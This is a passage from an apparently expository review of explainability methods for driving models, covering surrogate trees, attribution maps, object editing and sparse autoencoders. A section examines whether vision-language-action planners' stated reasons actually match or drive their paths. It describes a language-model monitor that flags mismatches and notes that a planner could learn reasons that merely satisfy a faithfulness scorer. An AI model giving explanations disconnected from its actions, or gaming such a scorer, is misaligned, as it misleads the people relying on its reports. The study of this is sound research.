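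Even for the trees, the results are estimates, not guarantees. To keep the calculation manageable, the software checked two drones at a time and represented the others by statistics from earlier flights. For a team of seven drones, Farooq and Iqbal put the worst-case error from this simplification at 1.68 percentage points. They state that the collision probability would still be below the limit, but adding the error to their estimate of 0.41 per cent gives about 2.1 per cent, which is above the limit.

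A copy can also perform as well as the original and still behave differently. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) used a decision tree to copy a network that balances a simulated pole. The tree kept the pole up in all 50 test runs, as the network did. But the tree switched rapidly between pushing one way and the other, while the network applied force smoothly. On a real machine this switching could cause severe wear, and someone who used the tree to predict the network's movements would wrongly expect them to be jerky.

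### Copies made only from observation

VIPER needs access to the network to check which action it would have taken. An outside investigator may have only recordings of a vehicle's behaviour. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this situation. An analyst describes each moment with readable statements, such as "pedestrian at kerb" or "light is green", then counts how often the agent takes each action in each situation and how often each new situation follows. The result is a graph of situations linked by probabilities.

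The analyst must choose how detailed the statements should be. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues observe that reliability and readability tend to conflict, since a description simple enough to understand may omit something that affects the agent's behaviour. If a car brakes for pedestrians at the kerb only when they face the road, a graph that omits which way they face can give only a braking probability. The graph also has no data on situations missing from the recordings, which may well include the rare ones that injure people.

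### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. If a surrogate matched the original model everywhere, no one would need the original, so a surrogate used as an explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent. Rudin concludes that people who cannot tell whether an explanation is correct cannot know whether to trust the original model either.

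An engineer can partly answer this by running both models on the case in question and seeing whether their outputs match. But Rudin also points out that two models can give the same output for different reasons, and comparing outputs cannot reveal this. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica imitated COMPAS with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race itself, and its outputs may vary with race only because race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data.

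A surrogate also gives engineers a second model to troubleshoot. A readable model avoids these problems because it is its own explanation.

Rudin argues that readable models are not inherently less accurate, at least for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful measurements. A list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicts reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent. Reading the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and fixing them improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have.

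Rudin proposes that no one should be allowed to deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable ones are on the same task.

### Readable trees that predict where a car is going

*GRIT* (Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2021) uses readable decision trees to estimate a vehicle's goal, such as which exit it will take at a junction. The trees are trained directly on recordings of traffic, so they are not copies of an opaque model.

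For each possible goal, a tree checks features such as the vehicle's speed, its angle in the lane and whether it is in the correct lane for that goal. It starts with a likelihood of 0.5 and multiplies it by a weight after each check. In one example, a car is in the lane for going straight on, which multiplies the likelihood by 1.97, but the car is angled to the left, which multiplies the likelihood by 0.30. The result is 0.291 (the weights here are rounded), so the car is probably not going straight on. The software then combines each goal's likelihood with how common that goal is to get its probability.

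Each tree reaches a prediction in at most seven questions, so a person can check any prediction by hand. A solver can also check general rules. At one T-junction, Brewitt and colleagues proved that a car in the left-turn lane always gets "turn left" as its most probable goal. The equivalent rule for going straight on failed because the solver found a counterexample, a slow, decelerating car in the straight-on lane, angled to the left and still far from the junction. The researchers decided that the tree was right and their rule was wrong, and then proved a weaker rule, that "straight on" always gets a probability above 0.2 when the car is in the lane for it.

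There were 47 trees across four locations. In 43 of them, being in the correct lane for a goal never makes that goal less likely. In 44, when a car has stopped and there is no stopped vehicle in front of it, an oncoming vehicle never lowers the likelihood of a goal that requires crossing that vehicle's path.

A later version, in *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022), also handles road users hidden from the car's sensors. A solver proved, for example, that at one kind of junction, hiding the area where oncoming traffic might be never makes the trees' prediction of a vehicle's goal more certain.

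### The reply from accuracy

In both projects, a neural network was the most accurate method overall. Brewitt and colleagues found that their trees performed about as well as the network at two of the four locations and slightly worse at the other two. In the later project, the network was also more accurate on a roundabout from a dataset not used to train either method.

This matters more in traffic than in some of Rudin's examples, because a wrong forecast can cause a crash. If a network correctly predicts a turn that the tree misses, the passengers are probably better off with the network, even though nobody can read it. Rudin's stricter proposal would allow the network in that case, since it rules out unreadable models only when a readable one performs equally well.

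The comparison does not show how much accuracy the trees lose by being readable, because in the later project the network received the full history of each vehicle's features, while the trees received only the current values. Giving the trees features that summarise the history might close part of the gap. The average difference in accuracy is also a poor guide to the dangerous cases, where a proof might be more useful than a slightly better score.

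A bigger limitation is that the trees need structured data. The experiments used recordings in which the position of every vehicle was already known. In a car, neural networks would have to extract this information from camera images and laser points, and a readable tree could not correct their errors, such as a missed cyclist. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, but argues that such networks can be made partly readable without losing accuracy.

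The trees also choose from a fixed list of goals. Uber's software in Tempe had readable rules too, but they assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Someone who checks readable rules can find such an omission more easily.

### Deploying the tree or explaining the network

Suppose an engineer copies a braking network into a decision tree and proves that the tree always brakes for a cyclist less than 10 metres ahead. If the company installs the tree in its cars to control the brakes, the proof holds in every situation where the perception software detects the cyclist. If the company keeps the network and uses the tree only to explain it, the proof doesn't cover the program that controls the brakes.

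A surrogate does not reliably share the original's faults either. Bastani and colleagues note that the original network did not have the tree's fault of missing the ball in simplified Pong. They had no way of knowing whether the network had other faults. Adding a question to the tree fixed it, but if a tree serves only to explain a network, a similar repair would leave the network unchanged.

The deployed tree may be less accurate than the network or produce less smooth motion, and a tree large enough to control a complicated robot may be too large to read. The company might accept the loss of readability, because a solver can still check the tree.

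Some methods use the tree only as an explanation. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) copies an agent into a decision tree, which a language model then uses to write explanations. The language model adds another step at which the explanation can depart from the original agent. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* warns that a language model asked to explain how an agent plays a game may draw on prior knowledge of the game instead of describing the agent accurately.

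A tree can still help an engineer decide what to test. If the tree's output is to brake at a junction because a cyclist is within 10 metres, the engineer can move the cyclist to 15 metres in the recording and run the network on the edited version. If the network still brakes just as hard, it was not braking because the cyclist was within 10 metres.

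## Camera-based driving models: image attributions and stated reasons

An engineer can remove a cyclist from a list of tracked objects by deleting one entry, but this is harder with a model that works directly from camera images. There, the cyclist is a patch of pixels, sometimes in two overlapping images, and the engineer has to replace those pixels with something. The nuScenes recordings contain six images for each moment, with about 1.4 million pixels each. Changing one pixel has almost no effect, so an explanation has to deal with groups of pixels, and there are far too many combinations of groups to test them all.

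A driving model's output also makes attribution harder. An image classifier gives each label a score, so an engineer can ask which pixels raised the score for "cyclist". A driving model outputs a series of future positions, which the engineer must first reduce to one number. The usual choice is the distance between the original path and the path the model plans after the images are changed. A swerve and a hard stop get the same number if both end equally far from the original path.

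### Saliency maps and attention maps

A gradient saliency map shows how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. It is quick to calculate, but it measures only the effect of tiny changes. If a car is already braking as hard as it can for a pedestrian, making the pedestrian slightly clearer doesn't change the braking, so the map may show the pedestrian as unimportant.

Many networks combine information from different parts of an image as a weighted average, and the weights are called attention. An attention map displays these weights, which the network calculates anyway. The map may not show which parts of the image the model used, because earlier layers have already mixed information from different places, so a high weight at one position may reflect something elsewhere in the image.

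Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer. This destroys what a network has learned, so a saliency map that reflects the learning should change. Maps from plain gradients changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant that produces sharper pictures, hardly did. The guided backpropagation maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without any training. Such a map can outline a pedestrian even if the network has learned nothing about pedestrians.

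Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention in networks that classify text and answer questions. The attention weights usually correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. Jain and Wallace could also often substitute very different weights and get nearly the same output. Neither experiment involved driving models, but both show that an attention map can look convincing without being faithful.

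### Searching six images for what matters

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, hid parts of the images and reran the driving model instead. They studied three end-to-end planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, on the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes. Their method divides each image into small regions of similar colour and puts the regions from all six cameras into one pool. It then looks for the regions that best account for the planned path, using this score for a set of regions S:

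F(S) = −a × (distance from the original path when only S is visible) + b × (distance from the original path when only S is hidden)

The weights a and b set the balance between the two parts. A high score means that the planner can nearly reproduce its path from S alone and plans a very different path without S. In this invented example, both weights are 1:

| Visible or hidden set | Distance with only this set visible | Distance with only this set hidden | Score |
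|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 m | 0 m | −9 |
| Sky | 8 m | 0 m | −8 |
| Lane marking | 4 m | 1 m | −3 |
| Cyclist | 3 m | 2 m | −1 |
| Cyclist and lane marking | 1 m | 4 m | 3 |

The search picks the cyclist first because adding it raises the score most, from −9 to −1. The cyclist's attribution is this gain, 8. Adding the lane marking then raises the score from −1 to 3, so its attribution is 4. To save time, the method ranks large groups of neighbouring regions first and then ranks the regions within each group.

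To check faithfulness, Yang and colleagues revealed regions in order of importance and measured how quickly the original path returned. Their method scored 0.77 to 0.78 (higher is better). An exhaustive version of the search scored 0.81 to 0.88, and RISE, an older method that hides regions at random, scored 0.59 to 0.74. But all three methods fill hidden regions with a fixed value, so, like LIME, they test the model on unrealistic inputs.

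### Using the maps to predict planning errors

Yang and colleagues suspected that a planner is more likely to fail when it relies on very little of what its cameras show, so they calculated three statistics from each attribution map:

- **Entropy** is −Σ p ln p, where p is a pixel's share of the total attribution. It is low when a few pixels in the six images have most of the attribution. If the attribution is spread evenly over N pixels, the entropy is ln N.
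- **Within-camera variance** measures how far the attribution spreads around its centre in each image.
- **The Gini coefficient** measures how unevenly the attribution is divided between cameras. With six cameras, it is 0 if all have equal shares and 5/6 if one camera has everything.

They combined the statistics in a simple model to predict two kinds of planning error. In the first, the planned path is far from the one the human driver took. In the second, the planned path overlaps another object's recorded position, which counts as a predicted collision because no car drove the planned paths.

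The table shows how well different kinds of information predict these collisions. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen case with a collision gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case without one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Information used | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and layout of objects in the scene | 0.611 | 0.552 | 0.635 |
| Statistics from RISE maps | 0.642 | 0.651 | 0.728 |
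| Statistics from the new maps | 0.768 | 0.770 | 0.765 |
| New maps and object layout | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.795 |

The statistics did about as well on scenes that Yang and colleagues had not used to fit the model, so they contain information about risk, not just about how crowded a scene is.

The warnings are far from reliable, though. If the model flags the 100 cases with the highest predicted risk out of 1,000 new ones, about 40 of them will be among the 100 with the largest path errors, and about 60 will be false alarms. If it flags 200, they will include a little over 60 of the worst 100.

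The car's current speed was a better warning of UniAD's path error than the three attribution statistics together, with a correlation of 0.40 compared with 0.30. Combining the statistics with speed and nine other measurements of the scene raised the correlation to 0.48, so the attribution maps still added some information. Speed was of little use as a warning of the other two planners' errors.

It is also unclear whether narrow reliance makes a plan risky. Yang and colleagues adjusted the signs of their results so that a higher value always means more risk, which hides the direction of each relationship. Their discussion lists "spatially diffuse" reliance among the patterns that accompany risk, although they originally reasoned that concentrated reliance would.

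The method took between 3 and 21 minutes per case, depending on the planner, so a moving car can't use it. It could help an engineer choose which recordings to inspect. Yang and colleagues caution that the statistics describe how a planner's reliance on the images is spread, not whether its path is correct.

### Editing one object out of the picture

Hiding a region leaves an obvious hole. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, replaced objects with realistic background instead. They tested Alpamayo 1, also known as Alpamayo-R1, an open driving model from Nvidia that can generate many possible paths for the same input. They chose one crowded moment from each of 210 nuScenes scenes and proceeded as follows:

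1. Detect the objects in the front camera's image and trace their outlines.
2. Use an image generator to replace one object with plausible background.
3. Sample several paths for the original image and several for the edited one, and average each set.
4. Measure the distance between the two mean paths.
5. Repeat this for every object and rank the objects by the size of the shift.

The main measure is

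shift = (1/T) Σ ‖ mean edited position at step t − mean original position at step t ‖

where the sum runs over the T time steps. The table gives the average result for some kinds of object:

| Object | Number tested | Average shift | Shift at the end of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m | 1.89 m |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.54 m | 1.45 m |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m | 1.42 m |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m | 1.40 m |
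| Person | 604 | 0.46 m | 1.32 m |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m | 0.98 m |

Some of this is what one would hope for. Traffic lights had a large effect for their size, and removing a red light shifted the path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one. (The researchers could identify the colour of only 119 lights.)

The rankings within scenes were stranger. In one scene, a tennis racket ranked first, and in another, a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one who was stepping into the car's path. Panda and colleagues describe such cases as more typical than exceptional.

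But the rankings also changed when they repeated the experiment on the same trained model with different random seeds, unlike Jost and colleagues, who retrained their models. Only 40 per cent of the objects in a scene's top three stayed there, and fewer than 15 per cent kept exactly the same rank, so an engineer who ran the test once could easily blame the wrong object.

### What the editing adds and the averaging hides

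Editing a car out of an image may leave behind its shadow, its reflection in a wet road or the red glare of its tail lights, and the model may respond to those. Removing a larger object also requires the generator to fill in more of the image. In Panda and colleagues' results, objects that covered more pixels tended to cause larger shifts. Buses probably matter more than distant cars, but some of the effect could come from the amount of editing. Replacing an equally large patch of empty road with more empty road would help to separate the effect of the editing from the effect of the object.

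Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) took more care over this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. Five people rated the results of three editing tools, and the researchers chose the one that best removed shadows, reflections and glare along with the object. It scored 4.6 out of 5, while the others scored 3.4 and 3.7. The researchers also discarded scenes with visible traces of the object or obvious faults in the background.

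Panda and colleagues also blanked every camera except the front one and gave Alpamayo a single still image. The model normally receives a short sequence of images from several cameras, so the results may not describe how it behaves in a car.

The mean path can also hide a change in behaviour. Suppose a van blocks the lane, and five of ten sampled paths pass it two metres to the left and five two metres to the right. The mean path runs straight into the van. If the engineer edits out the van and all ten paths now go straight ahead, the mean path hasn't moved, so the van gets a score of zero although every path changed.

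Random variation causes the opposite error. Suppose the end points of the sampled paths vary along the road with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. The mean of ten end points then has a standard error of 1.5/√10, or about 0.47 metres, and the difference between two independent means has a standard error of about 0.67 metres. That is about two-thirds of the 0.98-metre shift for an average car. Using the same random seed for both images may cancel some of the variation. Otherwise the engineer needs more samples, and should also compare two sets of paths for the unedited image to measure how much the mean moves by chance.

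Panda and colleagues also point out that several objects, such as a person on the crossing and two red traffic lights, can each be reason enough to stop. Removing them one at a time could then give all three low scores, even if the model responds strongly to them together.

### Models that produce a reason and a path

Some camera-based models also produce their own explanation in words. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 is a vision-language-action model, which combines a language model with a component that generates movements. It produces a sentence such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red", followed by a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

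The model can get from the images to the path without relying on the sentence, so the sentence may not offer what the passenger in the braking car wanted. In Alpamayo, the component that generates the path receives information from both the images and the text (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, *VLADriveBench*, 2026). Another model, ORION, compresses the results of its written reasoning into a single internal signal for its planner. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, notes that some designs produce the text and the path separately from the same visual information, so the path does not explicitly depend on the text.

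A stated reason, such as "stopping for a red light", can therefore fail in three ways. It is false if the light is green. It is true but doesn't match the planned path if the light is red and the car drives on. It can also be true and match the path without having affected it, if the model would have planned the same stop with any other sentence. Only this third failure requires an experiment to detect.

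### Rewriting the reason

Manalu and colleagues ran that experiment on four models. They kept the images the same, replaced the model's reason with an altered one, and let the model generate a new path. Any change of wording can disturb a network slightly, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

effect of an edit = shift in the path after the edit − shift in the path after the paraphrase

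For scale, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The figures are average shifts in metres:

| Change | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the reason | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Rewrite it with a different decision | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
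| Negate the decision | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 | 2.41 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

(The ORION figures come from a different dataset.)

Deleting the stated reason affected AutoVLA and ORION more than most changes to its meaning did. For ORION, replacing the reason with one that gave a different decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. For Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, deleting the reason changed almost nothing, but each of the three false reasons moved the path by about half a metre or more.

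Manalu and colleagues conclude that Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasons are only weakly connected to its driving, because even the strongest edit to those reasons moved its path 19 per cent as much as blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, since a car that loses its cameras should behave very differently. The same edit moved the end of the path by about 2.1 metres, which could matter a great deal beside a cyclist. A small effect counts against the stated reasons as an explanation, but it doesn't necessarily make the car more dangerous, because it is safer for a model to rely on its cameras than on a false sentence.

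Nguyen and colleagues found a stronger effect in a driving simulator. On an empty road, they repeatedly inserted a reason for Alpamayo 1.5 to brake for a car that wasn't there. After 5.9 seconds, it had travelled 20 metres less than it did with its own reasons. On another route, the model got stuck in all four trials, and its reasons mentioned imaginary speed bumps and animals. When the researchers replaced these reasons with an instruction to accelerate, it finished the route every time. The original reasons were false, but they helped explain why the car had stopped.

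The same experiment showed that ORION's reasons were misleading. Text that the model had produced while braking shortened its planned path by 0.44 metres on average, while the same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres and the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened it by 0.85 metres. The text therefore affected the path, but not through its meaning. Yet in many of the simulated situations, ORION's reasons matched its actions more often than Alpamayo's did, so someone who only compared the reasons with the driving would probably have trusted the wrong model.

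Alpamayo had never trained on images from this simulator. Nguyen and colleagues expect that this weakened its use of the images, so they treat the measured effects of the text as upper limits. On an empty road, the camera images also contain little that could contradict a false reason.

By contrast, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) report in *CausalDriveBench* that contradictory reasons left Alpamayo 1.5's path unchanged. However, they tested this on only one scene, while Manalu and colleagues used hundreds. The text therefore probably does influence this model, by an amount that depends on what the cameras show.

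Their larger experiment tested understanding by asking 13 models which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if something changed, such as a light turning red. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with accuracy in planning paths (−0.1). Alpamayo 1.5 got 37 per cent right, below the 46 per cent expected from guessing, while the general-purpose model they matched it with got 71 per cent. Formatting may explain some of this, because they counted any answer their software could not read as wrong. Still, a model that plans well may give poor answers about why the car acts as it does.

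### Checking whether the reason matches the path

Removing the object named in a reason tests whether the reason depends on the scene. When Manalu and colleagues did this, the new reasons no longer mentioned the missing object, but the new paths did not always match the new reasons. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 changed its reason from nudging right around a truck to nudging left, but the path stayed about the same.

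They also compared the directions the models stated with their original paths. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset. Alpamayo 1.5's did so in 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, no better than chance.

This result may be less damning than it looks, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by how far to the side the path ended, which also depends on how the road bends. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, give an example in which Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason was to nudge left around a rubbish bin, but the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading because the lane curved right. Relative to the centre of the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, as stated. If many of Alpamayo's stated movements are small nudges like this one, the curve of the road could easily determine which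 side the path ends on.

Yu and colleagues therefore judged 150 pairs of reasons and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 by hand, taking the lane into account. They considered 50 of the reasons unreliable, mostly because the scene did not support them. For example, one reason mentioned a vehicle directly ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. They considered 40 of the 52 reasons for following another vehicle reliable, but only 16 of the 42 reasons for changing lanes.

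Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 did not match the path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched, so a mismatch was a useful warning. The researchers chose the scenes to cover many kinds of driving, so these rates do not show how often such failures happen on ordinary trips.

They also built an automatic monitor, in which a separate language model compares the reason with the path and its position in the lane. The best version found 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 matching pairs. As a safety alarm, it caught 7 of the 9 unsafe paths but also went off for 18 of the 91 safe ones. The monitor can't catch a dangerous path that matches its reason. The evaluation left out the 50 unreliable reasons, which a monitor in a car would have to handle.

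A match still does not prove that the reason caused the path, as ORION shows. But the monitor is useful without that proof, because a passenger benefits from an alarm when the car is about to do something other than what it has announced.

Training might bring a model's stated reasons and its paths closer together. Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1 than in version 1.5, and they attribute the difference to reinforcement learning that rewarded the newer model for matching its path to its reason. That explanation is uncertain because version 1.5 also has a stronger base model and more training data. In addition, Manalu and colleagues state that Alpamayo-R1 had no reinforcement learning, while Yu and colleagues describe it as having had some.

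*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) trains a planner with rewards for both accurate paths and faithful reasoning. A second model estimates the faithfulness. The planner could learn to produce reasons that merely score well with the second model, so the result still needs tests that change the reason or the scene.

### A planner that reports which rules press on its path

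*Learning to Explain While Planning* (Ye, Lv and colleagues, 2026) replaces free text with scores for six driving rules: avoid collisions, stay in the lane, obey the speed limit, respect the car's physical limits, drive comfortably and make progress. Its diffusion planner, which refines random noise into a path, works from tracked objects and a map rather than camera images, so it avoids the problem of editing pictures.

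Each rule has a penalty that grows the further the path breaks the rule. For the speed limit, the penalty at each moment is roughly the square of the excess speed. The researchers call the gradient of the penalty the rule's pressure, because it measures how strongly a small change to the path would reduce the violation. The gradient with respect to speed is about 2 at 1 m/s above the limit, about 4 at 2 m/s above, and almost 0 well below the limit. The full calculation combines the gradients for every position in the path and scales the six rules so that they can be compared.

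Calculating these gradients took 63 milliseconds, so Ye and colleagues trained a small additional network to estimate them in 8 milliseconds from the planner's internal information. On three sets of simulated drives, the fast estimate picked the same dominant rule as the full calculation in 71 to 72 per cent of moments. Even if the full calculation were a perfect explanation, the fast estimate would therefore give a passenger the wrong rule in more than a quarter of moments.

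The scores were somewhat related to what happened next. Moments in the top tenth for collision pressure were about 1.6 times as likely as an average moment to be followed by a collision within two seconds. Correlations over time between a rule's score and the later risk of breaking that rule ranged from 0.12 to 0.32, and fell to about zero when the researchers shuffled the scores within each drive.

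They also used the rule costs to train the planner. On the hardest set of drives, this raised its collision-avoidance score from 87 to 92 out of 100 and its overall score from 68.9 to 70.6. On another set, collision avoidance improved slightly, but the overall score fell from 82.7 to 81.4 because the car made less progress.

Six scores leave less room for fabrication than a written reason, which could mention an animal that isn't there. But the small network only reads the planner's internal information and doesn't affect the path. Like a surrogate, it is a separate model that can misrepresent the original.

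A larger problem is that the pressure describes how a finished path should change, not why the planner chose it. Suppose the car slows early for a pedestrian and leaves a wide gap. The path is no longer close to breaking the collision rule, so the collision pressure is almost zero, even though the car slowed because of the pedestrian. The scores are more useful as a warning about rules the car may be about to break. To find out why it slowed, an engineer would still have to delete the pedestrian from the tracked objects and run the planner again. Ye and colleagues leave such tests to future work.

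## Features inside the network: sparse autoencoders and responsibility variables

A driving network turns camera images into a planned path by calculating long lists of numbers called activations. If an engineer knew which numbers stood for a cyclist or a red light, they could see what the network had detected in a scene, then change a number to test whether the path depended on it. Each number comes from a single neuron, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things because networks learn more features than they have neurons and store them in overlapping patterns.

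### Separating the overlapping patterns

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the activations as a new list, usually a longer one, in which most entries are zero. The entries are called units. Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?*, give the calculation as follows:

encoder: z = TopK(ReLU(W₁x))

decoder: x̂ = W₂z

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

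Here x is the list of activations and z is the list of units. The encoder multiplies x by a table of learned weights, sets negative results to zero (ReLU) and keeps only the k largest (TopK). The decoder approximately rebuilds the activations from those k values. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, the second penalises large or numerous unit values, and λ sets the balance between them.

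Suppose that a network stores three features in two neurons. A car ahead gives the activations (1, 0), a red light gives (0, 1) and a cyclist gives (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron responds to both cars and cyclists, so no single name fits it. An autoencoder with one unit per feature can rebuild (0.6, 0.8) perfectly in two ways:

| Car unit | Red-light unit | Cyclist unit | Sum of units |
|---|---|---|---|
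| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

The penalty favours the second way, so a cyclist activates the cyclist unit alone, and the unit is easy to name. But this relies on the simplest description being the right one. If the scene really contained a faint car and a faint red light, the autoencoder would still activate the cyclist unit.

Training uses no labels and leaves the driving network unchanged. Afterwards, people have to work out what each unit stands for.

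### Active features and attributed features

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) inserted sparse autoencoders into two end-to-end driving models, GTRS and iPad. Both models score a set of candidate paths and choose the best. GTRS has a separate output for each part of the score, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. Each autoencoder sits just before the scoring stage, so its units have a separate set of values for each candidate path.

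A unit is active if its value is above zero, which suggests that the model has registered the corresponding feature. A unit is attributed if it contributes to the score of the chosen path. To calculate attribution, Motzkus and Bernhard start from that score and pass it backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer in proportion to what each part contributed:

attribution of unit i = (zᵢwᵢ / Σ zⱼwⱼ) × score

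where wᵢ is the unit's weight in the next layer. In this invented example, the path goes straight on and its score is 1.0:

| Unit | Activation | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow markings at a left turn | 3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Car ahead | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Straight road | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The most active unit counts against the chosen path. Motzkus and Bernhard found the same pattern in a real scene. A unit for yellow markings at left turns was highly active because the car could have turned left, but its attribution was negative because the model chose to go straight.

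The distinction helps an investigator tell apart two faults that need different repairs. If a car hits a cyclist and the cyclist unit was inactive, the model probably failed to detect the cyclist. If the unit was active but had almost no attribution, the model detected the cyclist, but this had little effect on its output.

Attribution divides up a score without changing anything in the network. Motzkus and Bernhard therefore also replaced influential units with their average values, one at a time, and measured how much each of the model's outputs changed. This is a counterfactual test on a feature inside the network instead of an object in the scene.

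### Two errors

In GTRS, units that responded to a car ahead affected every part of the score, including the part for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that the model learned a spurious correlation, because a close car in front often means a junction or a light is nearby. If so, its traffic-light score might be less reliable at a red light where no other car is waiting.

They measured these effects for each unit on only the ten scenes in which it was most active, and did not show that the association causes traffic-light violations. The benchmark, NAVSIM, would hardly reveal such violations, since the model already scored 0.999 out of 1 for obeying lights.

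The other error was in iPad, where removing the rear camera's image did not change the units at all. The model had apparently learned to ignore that camera, which would be dangerous if it had to change lanes in front of a fast car. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that other models trained on NAVSIM's data do the same. An engineer could have found this without an autoencoder by removing the camera image and comparing the planned paths.

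### Switching off three units

Motzkus and Bernhard then set three of GTRS's units to zero in every scene. They chose unit 177 because it had a negative influence on several outputs, and units 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with it. The table shows the effect on the overall driving score and some of its parts, where 1 is best:

| Measure | All units | Three units off |
|---|---|---|
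| Overall score | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Staying on the road | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Keeping a safe time to collision | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Making progress | 0.64 | 0.54 |

The car drove more cautiously and didn't get as far. The original model, without an autoencoder, scored 0.52, so the change more than made up for the drop in score caused by inserting one.

This shows that the three units affect driving, but not what they mean. Motzkus and Bernhard chose the units for their influence and don't name them. They also report no comparison with switching off three other influential units, or with simply making the model prefer slower paths, which might have had a similar effect.

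Tests of different autoencoders give another reason for caution. A version with 1,024 units raised the score to 0.55 with every unit left on, so a small disturbance alone can improve this model's driving. A version with 128 units reproduced 98 per cent of the variance in the activations but lowered the score to 0.42, so the missing 2 per cent evidently mattered a great deal for choosing a path.

Motzkus and Bernhard preferred an autoencoder with 256 units, partly because individual units in it matched the car's speed, acceleration and route command most closely. They warn that an autoencoder with too many units may memorise particular scenes.

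### A left-turn unit in a trajectory predictor

Motzkus and colleagues' earlier study used a half-size version of Wayformer, the trajectory predictor that also appeared in the CausalAgents test. They placed an autoencoder between the part that summarises the scene and the part that turns the summary into paths. The autoencoder had 49,152 units, of which at most 128 could be active at once. After training, 26,999 units were active in at least some scenes, and the rest never were.

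The researchers named units by looking at the scenes that activated them most. One unit seemed to represent a slight right turn along a lane, and another dense traffic. A third responded to only one recorded scenario, which suggests memorisation. They acknowledge that some units had no clear meaning.

The researchers tested one name by raising the unit's value in randomly chosen scenes. The strongest examples for this unit, number 6958, were all left turns, and raising its value bent the predicted paths to the left. It also moved the predictions much further than the other units they tried. They describe this as a security risk, because someone who found an input that activated the unit could make the predictor forecast a turn that would not happen.

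The intervention is good evidence that the unit can produce a left turn in the forecast, but it is less useful for explaining why the predictor forecast one. If an engineer asks why the predictor expected a van to turn left, saying that the left-turn unit was active mostly restates the forecast. The engineer still needs to know whether the van's speed, its lane or a cyclist beside it activated the unit.

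Inserting the autoencoder also changed the forecasts. On average, the original model's most probable path was 26 centimetres from the closest path of the modified model. Motzkus and colleagues consider this low compared with the model's average error of 135 centimetres. But the measure, minADE, ignores probabilities, so it could miss a switch in the most probable forecast from going straight to turning. As with a decision tree copied from a network, the explanation fits the car exactly only if the company leaves the autoencoder in the driving software.

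### Whether the names hold up

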